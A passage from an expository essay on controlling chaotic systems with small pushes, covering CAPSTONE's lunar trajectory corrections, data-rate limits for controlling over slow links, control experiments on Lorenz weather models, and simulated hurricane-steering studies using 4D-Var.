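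The changes alter the spacecraft's direction but not its speed, so its energy stays constant and planners can reuse the rest of the calculated path. They can also use the original long path to plan missions to other destinations. That path cannot reach the model's islands of regular motion, which no chaotic path of that energy can enter, but a small extra push can move a spacecraft onto the edge of one, as happens at the end of this route.

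CAPSTONE, a 27-kilogram spacecraft launched in June 2022, took a route more like Hiten's. According to NASA (2022), it travelled about 1.54 million km from Earth, four times the distance to the Moon. The Sun's gravity reshaped its path there. Parker, Cheetham and colleagues (2022), in *CAPSTONE*, give about four months for the journey and only 17 m/s for the manoeuvre to enter lunar orbit. The launcher had to supply slightly more energy than for a direct flight.

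Gizmodo's *CAPSTONE on Target to Reach Lunar Orbit After Troubled Journey* reported that CAPSTONE's operators planned six course corrections. The first two required a total velocity change of about 62 m/s, more than three times as much as entering orbit. Most of this came from the second correction, of about 40 m/s, which was part of the original plan and gave the spacecraft a choice of many launch days, rather than being needed because of chaos.

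*Method calculates more efficient route between Earth and Moon* (La Banca, 2026) describes a search through 30 million simulated trips. The best one needs 58.80 m/s less velocity change than the most efficient route previously known.

### How long to trust a push

An uncorrected push, like a weather forecast, remains useful only until the starting error has grown too large. If the actor's measurement is wrong by η, the error reaches the width of the target after about

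ln(ε/η) / ln λ

steps. In the earlier example, the target was 0.001 wide and differences doubled at each step. With a measurement accurate to a millionth, she can trust a push for 10 steps, but the journey takes 15. She can still get there by measuring again after 5 steps. By then the error has grown to only about 0.00003, which is well within the range of her pushes, and the new measurement is good for the remaining 10 steps.

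Spacecraft have the same problem even before chaos amplifies their errors. When CAPSTONE's operators commanded a burn of 20.00 m/s, the engine delivered about 19.81 m/s. A spacecraft drifting in a straight line with that 0.19 m/s error uncorrected would be about 2,100 km off course after the 129 days that remained until arrival, which is more than the Moon's radius. The error was also larger than any mid-course change in Bollt and Meiss's route. A similar 1% error in that route's opening burn would put the spacecraft's velocity off by 7 m/s, far more than the planned course changes could correct.

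Bollt and Meiss expected a real mission to need extra corrections, because rockets are imprecise and the model leaves out the Sun, the other planets and the slightly oval shape of the Moon's orbit. CAPSTONE's navigators also had to deal with disturbances that nobody could have planned for. Leftover propellant kept pushing the spacecraft for up to 12 hours after a burn, and a solar panel that had not fully opened changed the pressure of sunlight on the spacecraft. In September a thruster fault set it spinning. NASA's *CAPSTONE Completes Successful Maneuver, Teeing Up Moon Orbit* reports that the team redesigned the remaining manoeuvres to work around a faulty valve.

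Operators therefore plan from the start to correct the course. *CAPSTONE Trajectory Correction Maneuver a Success*, from Advanced Space, which ran the mission, describes the first correction as a way to clean up expected launch errors. The number of corrections a mission needs depends on how accurate the earlier ones are. South Korea's Danuri orbiter took a similar route between August and December 2022, and SpaceNews reported that its operators skipped one planned correction because the previous manoeuvre had been accurate enough.

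On the five questions, a single targeting push resembles the push made by the actor who knew the doubling map's starting value. The destination depends on the push, the actor can name that destination in advance, and a slightly different push would take the system somewhere else. This is optimization at a distance in a stronger sense than any single correction to the ribbon, because many steps of chaotic motion separate the push from its target. But disturbances along the way would make the system miss the target, and the actor needs a precise measurement at the start and an accurate model of the whole journey. Repeated corrections make the result much more robust and reduce the precision she needs at the start, though she still needs the model to calculate each new push.

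She also needs the measurements and commands to get through in time. About 12 hours after the launcher's upper stage sent it towards the Moon, CAPSTONE lost radio contact for 43 hours, and its first correction took place 49 hours late. The navigators had estimated that the correction would take about 15.3 m/s if made 30 hours after deployment, 18.9 m/s after 54 hours and 22.3 m/s after 79 hours, so each day of delay would add roughly 3.5 m/s. They used 21.6 m/s. The slow route left them time to recover, and Parker and colleagues think the same failure might have ended the mission on a direct flight to the Moon.

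## An unstable system controlled over a slow data link

CAPSTONE's operators could go 43 hours without contact because the spacecraft's errors grew slowly. When errors grow quickly, even a link that never fails may carry too little information to correct them. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) gives the example of robot submarines, which have to coordinate through water, where fast communication is difficult. Control theorists have worked out how many bits per step such a link must carry, which depends on how fast the system amplifies small differences.

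### Counting intervals

Let x be a number that a controller wants to keep near zero. At each step the system multiplies x by a, a disturbance z shifts it, and the controller subtracts a push u:

next x = a × x + z − u

A sensor measures x exactly, but at each step it can send the controller only one of M possible messages. The link therefore carries R = log₂ M bits per step.

Suppose for now that there are no disturbances, and that the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. The M messages can divide this interval into at most M parts, so at least one part has a width of L/M or more. The system then stretches that part by a factor of |a|. The push can move the stretched part but can't narrow it, because the controller has to subtract the same u wherever in the part x happens to be. In the worst case, the controller's new interval is therefore at least |a|L/M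 wide. It can shrink at every step only if M is larger than |a|, which means

R > log₂ |a|

Each step adds log₂ |a| bits of uncertainty about x, and each message removes at most R bits. This argument holds for any code, however much memory and computing power the sensor and the controller have.

### Two bits and three bits

Now let a be 4, so that the threshold is 2 bits per step, and let a disturbance move x by up to 1 in either direction. If the messages divide the interval equally, its next width is

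4L/M + 2

With 2 bits there are four messages, which is just enough to cancel the stretching. The disturbances still add 2 to the width at each step, so it grows from L to L + 2. An interval that starts 8 wide is 10 wide after one step, 12 after two and 208 after a hundred.

With 3 bits there are eight messages, and the next width is L/2 + 2. Suppose x lies between −4 and 4, and the message places it between 2 and 3. Multiplying by 4 puts it between 8 and 12. The controller subtracts 10, which leaves it between −2 and 2, and the disturbance widens this to between −3 and 3. The width of the interval has fallen from 8 to 6. It then falls to 5 and 4.5 and approaches 4, so the controller can keep x within about 2 of zero for as long as the link works.

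Five messages are already enough. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that with random disturbances the smallest sufficient number is always a, rounded down, plus one. Additional messages keep x closer to zero, and they also reduce the force that the controller needs:

| Messages per step | Bits per step | x stays within | Largest push needed |
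|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | no limit | no limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | 5 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.33 | 5 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1 | 4 |

The controller can also hold x near another value, such as 10. The system would otherwise carry x from 10 to 40 in one step, so the controller adds 30 to every push. This takes more force but no more bits per step.

Without control, the range of possible values of x would quadruple at every step. Keeping x in the same place for another step therefore adds about 2 bits of optimization, measured against the uncontrolled reference distribution. After ten steps, the controller has supplied roughly 20 bits of optimization and received 30 bits from the sensor.

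### Disturbances without a limit

A fixed set of intervals fails if disturbances have no maximum size, because one will eventually push x far outside the range the messages cover. Kostina and colleagues' controller handles such disturbances even when the link carries only one bit per step, provided that a is less than 2 and very large disturbances are rare enough.

At most steps the bit gives the sign of x, which halves the controller's interval. At the other steps, which follow a fixed schedule, the bit indicates whether x is still inside the interval. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and enlarges the interval by a large factor at every step until it contains x again, then resumes halving it. The average size of x stays bounded, although no bound holds for x at every moment. Kostina and colleagues extend the result to links with a constant delay and to links that lose a small fraction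 of messages.

Noisy links are harder to judge. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (2025) proves that, for nonlinear continuous-time systems, a link's capacity must be at least the information rate that the control task requires. But it also cites an argument that a link can meet this requirement and still be inadequate. Capacity measures how much information gets through in the long run, and a high-capacity link can take a long time to correct errors. If a is 4, an error left uncorrected for ten steps grows about a millionfold.

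### The data-rate theorem

Most systems have more than one variable. A linear system stretches or shrinks differences by a fixed factor in each of several directions, and mathematicians call these factors eigenvalues. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilize such a system only if

R > Σ log₂ |η|

where the sum covers every eigenvalue η whose size is at least 1. Any rate above this threshold is enough if the sensor and controller use a suitable code. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), various researchers proved versions of the theorem under different assumptions. Tatikonda and Mitter proved one of the more general versions, and Nair and Evans proved one for systems with random disturbances.

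The sum leaves out the directions in which differences shrink, because shrinking in one direction does not stop the spreading in others. Suppose a system has factors of 4, 2 and ½. The controller needs 2 bits per step for the first direction and 1 for the second, or 3 bits in all. The volume of a small cloud of possible states grows only fourfold per step, but calculating the bits from that growth would give 2, which is too low because the shrinking in the third direction offsets the spreading in the second.

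A nonlinear system stretches differences by different amounts in different places. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues proved that the same formula holds for bringing such a system to a chosen fixed point and keeping it there, with the eigenvalues calculated at that point. Their scheme first uses a high data rate to bring the system close to the point, where it behaves almost like a linear one. This phase takes a limited time, so it doesn't affect the long-run average data rate.

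At r = 3.9, the logistic map multiplies deviations from its fixed point by 1.9, so holding it there takes at least log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93, bits per step. The controller described earlier used far more, since it read x to several decimal places each time.

### Staying inside a region

Often a controller only has to keep a system inside some region, such as a safe range of operating conditions. In 2004 Nair, Evans, Mareels and Moran defined topological feedback entropy as the lowest data rate at which this is possible. Colonius and Kawan later introduced an equivalent quantity, invariance entropy, which is easier to explain.

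Fix a number of steps n and list complete sequences of pushes, each decided in advance. The list must be long enough that, for every starting state in the region, at least one sequence keeps the system inside for all n steps. Let N(n) be the length of the shortest such list. A controller that has received k bits can choose among at most 2ᵏ sequences, so it needs at least log₂ N(n) bits. Invariance entropy is the long-run value of

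log₂ N(n) / n

Suppose the system that multiplies by 4 has a region from −1 to 1 and no disturbances. A given sequence of pushes can keep the state in the region only for starting states that are still within 2 of one another after n steps, so those starting states fit in an interval of width 2/4ⁿ. Covering the whole region takes at least 4ⁿ sequences, which again gives 2 bits per step.

In a chaotic system the data rate can be lower, because part of the stretching moves the state around inside the region without pushing it out. Suppose a rule triples a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, and the controller has to keep x out of the middle third. For any fixed sequence of pushes, a third of the remaining starting states land in the middle third at each step. After n steps the sequence has worked for only (2/3)ⁿ of the starting states, so the controller needs at least (3/2)ⁿ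 sequences to cover them all, which takes log₂(3/2), or about 0.585, bits per step. The tripling produces log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of uncertainty per step. The difference of exactly 1 bit corresponds to the choice between the two outer thirds, which the controller can leave to the system.

Kawan proves a general inequality of this kind for a class of chaotic sets called uniformly hyperbolic, under some further conditions. The required rate is at least the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents minus the entropy of the motion that stays inside the set, where this difference is minimized over the possible long-run patterns of motion. Kawan shows that the bound is exact in two extreme cases, both for systems that the controller changes only slightly. If the region contains an attractor that the controller can reach, the required rate is zero, because the system stays there by itself. If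 the set is a single periodic orbit, the motion inside it has zero entropy, so the required rate is the full sum.

*Invariance Entropy of Hyperbolic Control Sets* (Da Silva and Kawan, 2014) gives an upper limit based on the exponents of periodic orbits. The limit applies to regions where the controller can bring any state as close as it likes to any other. Roughly, the controller can move the system to one of the less unstable orbits and hold it there.

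### When the rate equals the sum of the exponents

For a linear system, the logarithms of the eigenvalues' magnitudes are the Lyapunov exponents, so the minimum data rate given by the data-rate theorem is always the sum of the positive ones. For a chaotic system, the required rate depends on the task. Keeping the state somewhere on the attractor takes no information. Holding it on one unstable orbit takes the sum of that orbit's positive exponents, which usually differ from the attractor's averages. In the tripling example, holding x on the orbit that alternates between ¼ and ¾ would take 1.585 bits per step, nearly three times the minimum for staying out of the middle third.

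The attractor's own exponents matter for following a typical chaotic path or keeping the system close to one. Either task requires receiving information as fast as the motion produces it, a rate called the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. This rate equals the sum of the positive exponents if the attractor has an SRB measure, a long-run distribution of states that is spread smoothly along the directions in which differences grow.

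Lorenz's 1963 model, at its usual settings, has one positive exponent of about 0.906 per unit of time. Exponents use natural logarithms, so converting to bits means dividing by ln 2:

0.906 / 0.693 ≈ 1.3 bits per time unit

A typical circuit in the model takes about 0.7 time units, so an observer needs roughly 0.9 bits per circuit. This is slightly less than the one bit needed to report which way the fluid turns next if both directions were equally likely and unpredictable. If the observer receives nothing for ten time units, a small error grows about 8,600-fold, which is a loss of about 13 bits.

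A real sensor has to send more than this minimum. *Energy-Efficient State Estimation with 1-Bit Sensing* (2025) uses the Lorenz model to test a method for cheap, low-power devices. Each sensor reports only whether a noisy reading is above or below an adjustable threshold. The model has three variables, with one sensor for each, so every round of readings yields three binary digits. But a digit the observer could have predicted adds no information, and one flipped by noise is misleading, so the three digits carry less than three bits of information about the state.

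### Information without instability

All of these rates come from instability. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (Yao, 2026) constructs a system in which nothing grows, but the controller still needs a steady supply of information. The construction answers a question that Kawan left open for more than fifteen years.

In Yao's system, one variable never changes and stores an endless list of instructions, each +1 or −1. The controller is supposed to apply one instruction per unit of time. A second variable shrinks exponentially and multiplies the effect of the controller's actions, so late mistakes have almost no effect. The target set contains only the states that result from following the list perfectly. Staying exactly inside it for T units of time requires a different sequence of actions for each of the 2ᵀ possible lists of T instructions, so the controller needs 1 bit per unit of time forever.

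If the controller may stray any fixed distance, however small, from the target set, only the early instructions matter. For a tolerance of a millionth, it needs roughly the first 14 instructions, and after that any action will do, so the long-run rate drops to zero. Yao therefore separates exact control from approximate control. The steering discussed so far has always allowed some tolerance. The magnetic ribbon, for example, only had to stay near its orbit.

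### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

The data-rate theorem concerns a task that goes on indefinitely. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, instead limit what a controller can achieve in a single step. They measure uncertainty about the system by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely states. Their bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

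Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy when the controller observes the system before acting, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without observing it. I is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's choice of action, which measures how much information about the state the controller has obtained and used. Each bit of this information therefore adds at most one bit to the entropy reduction possible without observation.

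Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. An observation narrows the range of states the controller considers possible, reducing its uncertainty by I bits on average. The controller then applies one action to every state in that range, as a controller that couldn't observe would if it started from the same range. This removes at most ΔH(open) more. Somebody who hasn't seen the observation is at least as uncertain about the result as the controller, so the total reduction can't exceed I + ΔH(open). The proof requires ΔH(open) to be the largest reduction possible without observation from any starting distribution, because an action that does little for the original distribution may work well on a narrower one.

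Suppose the system is a fair coin lying on a table, and the controller may turn it over or leave it. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the entropy. If a sensor reports the coin's face correctly nine times in ten, each reading gives the controller 0.53 bits of information about the face. The controller can then reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, the most the bound allows, by turning the coin over whenever the sensor reports tails.

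The bound also implies the data-rate threshold. In the system that multiplies x by a, the uncertainty grows by log₂ |a| bits at each step whichever push is applied, so ΔH(open) is −log₂ |a|. The controller therefore has to gain at least log₂ |a| bits at each step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

Touchette and Lloyd tested the bound on the logistic map by simulating about 10,000 controlled trajectories for each of four fixed points. When the sensor reported only which cell of a grid contained x, the controlled states filled an interval slightly wider than the predicted minimum. With Gaussian noise in the sensor, the controller fell further short of the bound.

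They calculated the minimum from the attractor's average exponent, although the controlled map stays near the fixed point. At r = 3.929, the average exponent corresponds to differences growing by a factor of 1.73 per step, but at the fixed point they grow by a factor of 1.93. The true minimum is therefore a little higher than the one they used, which probably explains some of the gap.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a similar approach to turbulent flow along a wall, where the controller's task is to reduce drag.

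### Why one bit can still unlock many

The bound may seem to conflict with the earlier example, in which a coin toss decided whether a 1,000-digit binary number had to be odd or even. Seeing the toss raised an actor's control from about 500 bits to 999.

Suppose she puts one particular message in the first 999 digits and leaves the last digit free to match the coin. If she can't see the coin, those 999 digits arrive correctly half the time and as zeros otherwise, so the entropy of the result is 1 bit. If she can see it, the message always arrives and the entropy is 0. Observing one bit therefore reduces the entropy by one bit, which is consistent with the bound.

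The other 498 or so bits appear only in her channel capacity, which depends on how many different messages she could have sent. Losing half the messages adds one bit of uncertainty to any single result, but it halves the amount she can send.

In the unstable systems in this section, a push shifts x by the same amount wherever x is, so they contain nothing like the lock that dr s described. Each extra bit of knowledge halves the interval in which x can end up, which at most doubles the number of separate targets the controller can distinguish.

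### Less force, more information

Kawan notes that chaos control can stabilize a system with little energy, but in the system that multiplies by 4, using less force requires more information. Ten steps multiply a push by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so an actor who wants to move x by 1 in ten steps' time needs a push of only about a millionth. The same ten steps also multiply any error in her estimate of x by about a million. If she wants a single push to bring x to within 1 of a chosen value, she has to know the starting value to about a millionth. That takes 20 more bits than she would need in a system that did not amplify differences, one for each time amplification halves the push she needs.

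With feedback, she can receive a little over 2 bits at every step instead of 20 additional bits at the start, as long as the bits arrive in time and she can keep pushing.

However, feedback doesn't let her make her pushes arbitrarily small. The system amplifies disturbances as well as her pushes, and in the table even a controller with unlimited information needed pushes up to four times as large as the biggest disturbance. The adjustments to the ribbon could be small because the laboratory kept other influences on it even smaller. Someone using one butterfly to steer the weather would have to correct for the wingbeats of all the others, which are just as strong.

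## A simple weather model kept on one side of its attractor

A simulated atmosphere has no other small disturbances unless the programmer adds them, so it is the easiest place to test whether small pushes can steer the weather. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, began with Lorenz's 1963 model of a fluid that turns one way for a while and then the other. The model's attractor has two wings, one for each direction, and the variable x is positive on one and negative on the other. One circuit takes about 75 simulation steps, and the model changes sides every 2.3 circuits on average. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it on one side.

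In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, one run of the model stands in for nature. The controller receives only noisy measurements of that run and may add small pushes to it. Meteorologists already use simulated runs like this to test new observing systems, by checking how well a forecaster can reconstruct the simulation from imperfect data. Miyoshi and Sun added the pushes and called the result a control simulation experiment.

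### The control loop

Every 8 steps, the controller measures all three variables, each with a random error of typical size 1.4. Between measurements, it uses the model's equations to run forward three slightly different estimates of nature's state. When a measurement arrives, the controller moves the estimates towards it by an amount that depends on how much they differ from one another and how noisy the measurement is. This procedure, the ensemble Kalman filter, reduces the typical error to 0.32.

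The controller then runs all three estimates further ahead, by four circuits (301 steps) in the most successful setting. If none of them switches sides, it does nothing until the next measurement. If any does, the controller compares that forecast with one that stays. The two started from nearly the same state, so the difference between them is a small change that can determine whether nature switches. The controller scales this difference to a fixed length, such as 0.05, and adds it to nature at each of the next 7 steps. If all three forecasts switch, it looks for one that stays among forecasts made from earlier measurements. The process repeats with the next measurement.

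The controller forecasts four circuits ahead but revises its plan after about a tenth of a circuit, so a forecast can be wrong about the fourth circuit and still be useful.

### How often it worked

For each setting, Miyoshi and Sun did 40 runs of 8,000 steps and counted a run as successful only if nature never changed sides. A run lasts about 106 circuits, in which an uncontrolled model would switch sides about 46 times. With pushes of 0.05 and forecasts of four circuits, 39 of the 40 runs succeeded.

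With forecasts shorter than about 2.5 circuits, very few did, probably because short forecasts show a coming switch too late for the controller's pushes to grow enough to prevent it. Seven pushes of 0.05 in the same direction move the state by 0.35. At the average rate given by the model's Lyapunov exponent, this difference grows to only about 0.7 after one circuit, which is small in a model where x ranges from nearly −20 to 20. After four circuits it grows to about 5, which is often enough to decide which side the model is on.

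Each push is small, about a sixth of the error in the controller's estimate, but the seven pushes between two measurements add up to slightly more than that error. Without control, nature's state moves by 0.96 in a typical step, so a push of 0.05 is about a twentieth of its ordinary motion. When kept on one side, it moves by only about 0.58 per step, and Miyoshi and Sun suggest that the pushes move it towards calmer parts of the attractor.

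Larger pushes did not help. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 40, with forecasts of four circuits:

| Size of each push | All three variables measured | Only x measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 36 |

The last column shows that, surprisingly, the controller usually did better when it measured only x, even though its estimates were nearly three times less accurate. In the doubling map, knowing fewer digits always meant less control. The difference is probably due to the rule for when to act. Less accurate estimates are more spread out, so at least one of the three forecasts is more likely to switch, which gives the controller an earlier warning. Sawada (2024) repeated the experiment in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* and found something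 similar. The method worked only after Sawada artificially widened the spread of the estimates, probably because it needs examples of both switching and staying. A controller that made better use of accurate measurements should not perform better without two of them.

### Random pushes and failed pushes

Miyoshi and Sun also tried pushes in random directions and found them ineffective, though they give no success rate. The model amplifies random pushes too, so they change when nature switches sides, but they are about as likely to cause a switch as to prevent one. Random pushes also partly cancel one another. Seven pushes of 0.05 in independent random directions typically move the state by only about 0.13, compared with 0.35 if they all pointed the same way. The controller's pushes steer nature because it uses a forecast to choose their direction.

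Many of the chosen pushes also seemed to fail. Miyoshi and Sun compared what nature would do over the forecast period with and without each set of seven pushes. Some sets prevented a switch, some were false alarms because nature would have stayed on the same side anyway, and some failed to prevent a switch.

To test whether the failed pushes mattered, Miyoshi and Sun repeated the runs without them. This is possible only in a simulation, since it requires knowing nature's future. For pushes of 0.2 or less, the success rate fell considerably. Leaving out the false alarms made little difference.

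A simplified calculation shows how failed pushes can help. Suppose that nature is heading for a switch and that its state is 1 unit away from the nearest state from which it would not switch. Each set of pushes reduces this gap by 0.35 units, but chaos then widens what remains by about 7.5% before the next measurement. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.70, then to 0.37, then to 0.03, and the fourth set closes it. The first three sets each fail, since nature would still switch if the controller stopped there, but without them the fourth would have failed too. If we judged each set separately by whether it prevented the switch, we would count only the last one as useful.

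Because the gap also widens by itself, pushes below a certain size can never close it. This may be why the number of successful runs dropped from 39 to 2 when the pushes shrank from 0.03 to 0.02.

With pushes larger than 0.2, the pattern reversed, and leaving out both the failed pushes and the false alarms improved the results. At 0.5, a single push moves nature further than the model itself does in a typical controlled step, so one well-timed push can prevent a switch, but an unnecessary one can do real harm.

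### Better ways to choose the push

Miyoshi and Sun's controller uses only two of its forecasts to choose the direction of each push, and all its pushes are the same size. Later researchers improved on both.

In *Reducing manipulations in a control simulation experiment based on instability vectors*, Ouyang, Tokuda and Kotsuki (2023) adjusted the size of the pushes. At each step, they calculated the growth rate of the fastest-growing small difference. In runs that stayed on one side, this rate rarely went much above 0.0296, whereas without control it reached 0.0312. Their controller therefore begins with a push of 0.010 and tries slightly larger ones until the model predicts that the rate will stay below 0.0296. In one test, a push of 0.010 was too small to prevent a switch and 1.4 was too large. Miyoshi and Sun's 0.05 worked, but so did the 0.021 chosen by the new rule.

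The rule succeeded in 39 of 40 long runs. In a 500-step comparison, it pushed nature at 112 steps, while the fixed-size method pushed at 312. A second version, with pushes capped at 0.05, cut the total amount of pushing by about 20% but had to push more often than the first.

Ouyang and colleagues also started the original method at 400 different moments. It usually failed if x was between 15 and 20 when control began. Lorenz noticed in 1963 that the model tends to change sides after x becomes large, so in these cases the controller probably started too late.

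Sawada turned the Kalman filter into a controller. Normally, the filter adjusts its estimate of the present state to agree with a real measurement. Sawada gives it an invented future measurement that places nature on the positive side at the end of the forecast. The filter then calculates how the present state would have to change for the forecast to match that measurement. The controller makes this change to nature as well as to its own estimates. Vonich and Hakim made a similar calculation with GraphCast, but they could change only the forecast.

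With suitable settings, Sawada's method kept nature on one side for all 16,000 measurement cycles, or about 1,700 circuits. Miyoshi and Sun's method did not always succeed in the same test, even with its best settings. Sawada's method also needed smaller pushes than theirs when both used forecasts of the same length. It could work with much shorter forecasts, but then it needed larger pushes because their effects had less time to grow.

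The smaller pushes changed the fluid's natural motion more than the larger ones did. With 300-step forecasts and smaller pushes, x stayed between 6.5 and 10.5, close to an unstable steady state at about 8.5 where the fluid would turn at a constant speed. With shorter forecasts and larger pushes, x moved over much more of the positive side. At one setting, control using long forecasts even drove the model off its original attractor. Somebody who wanted to prevent reversals but otherwise leave the fluid alone might therefore prefer the larger pushes.

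### From three variables to a map of winds

In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) tried to keep large eddies from becoming too strong in Lorenz's 1984 weather model. One of the model's variables is the strength of the jet stream, and two describe the eddies, which draw energy from it. To reflect the seasons and continual disturbances of real weather, they varied the temperature difference between equator and pole over the year and added random noise to the state at every step.

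One of the two controllers acts when small differences are about to grow unusually fast. The other decides when to act using a statistical model instead of Lorenz's equations. This model, fitted to a long uncontrolled simulation, sorts the weather into nine types and estimates the chance of moving from one type to another at each time of year. One type accounted for more than 90% of the strongest eddies. When the chance of entering it becomes too high, the controller looks for a small push that reduces the danger. In a run of 2,000 steps, it acted at only 2.5% of them, and the highest peaks in eddy strength became substantially lower.

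These models have no geography, so a push cannot be applied in the wrong place. Lorenz's 1996 model has 40 variables arranged in a ring, like weather stations around a circle of latitude, and each variable is affected by its neighbours. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme values in this model, even though the controller's measurements were noisy and incomplete.

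In *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control for spatially localized suppression* (2026), Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues allowed the controller to push only one point of the ring at a time. Sawada's method provides an initial choice of where to push and how hard. The controller then draws 40 random variations on this choice, simulates the effect of each, and combines the variations, giving much more weight to those that work best.

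Over 146,000 steps, the 40 variables reached the danger level of 12 or more about 7,620 times, compared with 7,820 times under Sawada's method alone. The average push was also 13% smaller. But Kuroki and colleagues give no count for an uncontrolled run of this model, so we can compare the two methods but can't tell how many extreme values either prevented. Drawing the 40 candidates without Sawada's suggestion led to only 6,650 extreme values, but the pushes were twice as large. Random pushes can evidently be useful if the controller simulates them first and chooses among them.

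Kuroki and colleagues then tested their method on a simplified model of flow near the Earth's surface, on a grid of 128 by 128 points. They tried to reduce the strongest wind inside a small square, again by changing one grid point at a time, with forecasts about 12 hours ahead. They tested eight squares, with five ten-day simulations for each. For almost all of the squares, their method produced a lower maximum wind than Sawada's and used smaller pushes. But the squares were all in the same part of the map, and most overlapped, so the results don't show that the method would work equally well elsewhere.

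### What the controller chose and what it knew

The pushes affect which side of the attractor nature is on, and the experimenters specified the side they wanted in advance. Without control, nature is on the positive side half the time. With pushes of 0.05, the probability that it is there at any given moment is at least 39 in 40, which is about 0.8 bits of optimization. Staying there for a whole run is a much narrower target, because an uncontrolled run would switch sides dozens of times.

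The experimenters can easily choose the other side instead, because Lorenz's equations stay the same if x and y both change sign. This gives them one bit of choice. In the wind model, they can choose which square to protect.

As with the ribbon, the controller keeps acting on this choice. But it aims each set of pushes at what nature will do over the next four circuits, while the ribbon's corrections were aimed only one cycle ahead. The controller also tolerates inaccurate measurements, and it did about as well when they arrived every 25 steps instead of every 8. Ouyang and colleagues found that it can still lose control if it starts too late. In Lorenz's 1963 model it faces no outside disturbances, though Liu and colleagues' controllers did.

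The controller's greatest advantage is that, in almost all of these experiments, it forecasts with the same model that produces nature, so only the present state is uncertain. More measurements can reduce that uncertainty, but they would not correct a faulty model, which might predict the wrong effect for a push at every measurement. Small errors in the same direction would accumulate, just as small pushes do. Kuroki and colleagues leave model error for future work, along with the question of how their pushes affect the weather outside the protected square.

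The controller can also apply exactly the push it has calculated, and it updates its estimates to account for that push. Even CAPSTONE's engine was slightly inaccurate, and nobody has a comparable device for pushing the atmosphere. In Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*, Eugenia Kalnay of the University of Maryland suggested briefly changing the drag of wind turbines, but stressed that this was hypothetical. It may help that the controller doesn't need to push every variable, since pushing only y or only z was effective in Lorenz's 1963 model.

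Liu and colleagues' statistical model is a partial exception, because it differs from the equations that generate the simulated nature. But they fitted it to a long record of that simulation, and their controller could observe all three variables directly. They consider it computationally impractical to search for the best push in a full physics-based model of the atmosphere, and hope to use machine-learning weather models instead. Those models run quickly and forecast well, but the ones Selz and Craig tested lacked a realistic butterfly effect, so a controller that relied on one could badly misjudge what a small push would do to the real atmosphere.

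## A simulated hurricane moved to a chosen coast

In a full weather model, a push can change the temperature and wind at thousands of points at once, and the target can be a real coastline. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed that people might one day control the weather with a series of small, precisely calculated changes to the atmosphere. Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues restate his hypothesis in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*: the more accurately we observe and predict the atmosphere, the smaller the changes we will need. The same is true of the doubling map, where an actor who knows more digits of the starting value can act earlier and with a smaller push.

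Hoffman also suggested using solar power stations in orbit to heat the atmosphere with microwaves, at frequencies near 183 GHz that water vapour absorbs. Small changes in frequency would change the altitude at which the beam heats the air. One station might deliver 6 gigawatts to an area two kilometres square.

### Iniki and Andrew

Hoffman's group tested the calculation on simulations of two hurricanes from 1992, Iniki and Andrew. They adapted 4D-Var, a method weather services use to prepare forecasts. It looks for the smallest change to the estimated starting state that makes the next few hours of the simulation fit the observations. It does this by running a linearized version of the weather model backward from the misfit to calculate how much each starting value contributed. Hoffman's group replaced the observations with a goal, as Sawada later did in the Kalman filter.

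The real Iniki struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai. In *Using 4D-VAR to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner aimed to place the simulated storm about 100 km further west after six hours. Ten rounds of adjustment brought it very close to that position. Their model's 40 km grid and simple physics could hardly sustain a hurricane, so they had to make the simulated sea warmer than the real one. In *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather*, Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn (2011) report that in later Iniki experiments the storm reached the target position, continued parallel to its old track and missed Kauai. The method worked less well when it could change only the temperature.

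For Andrew, which devastated southern Florida, the group tried to reduce damage instead of choosing a position. They assumed that winds below 25 metres per second do no damage and winds above 90 destroy everything. For a wind speed U in between, the fraction of property lost is

½ × [1 − cos(π × (U − 25)/65)]

Slowing the wind from 60 to 40 metres per second therefore cuts the loss from 56% to 13% of a property's value. The method multiplied this fraction by the value of the property at each grid point and added up the results every 15 minutes from the fourth hour to the sixth.

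*Using 4D-VAR to Minimize Property Damage in an MM5-Simulated Hurricane* allowed changes only to the starting temperature. The changes formed rings of warmer and cooler air around the storm, mostly of about 1°C, with isolated changes of up to 5°C near its centre. In the published version of the experiment, no damaging winds remained over land after six hours, but by the eighth hour they had returned and were spreading inland. The changes had travelled to the centre of the hurricane as waves and briefly turned some of the wind's energy into heat during the period when damage was counted. In an experiment with Hurricane Iniki that counted damage only at the six-hour mark, the winds dropped at that moment and quickly recovered. The calculation met the goal as written, but protecting Miami would have required a longer calm.

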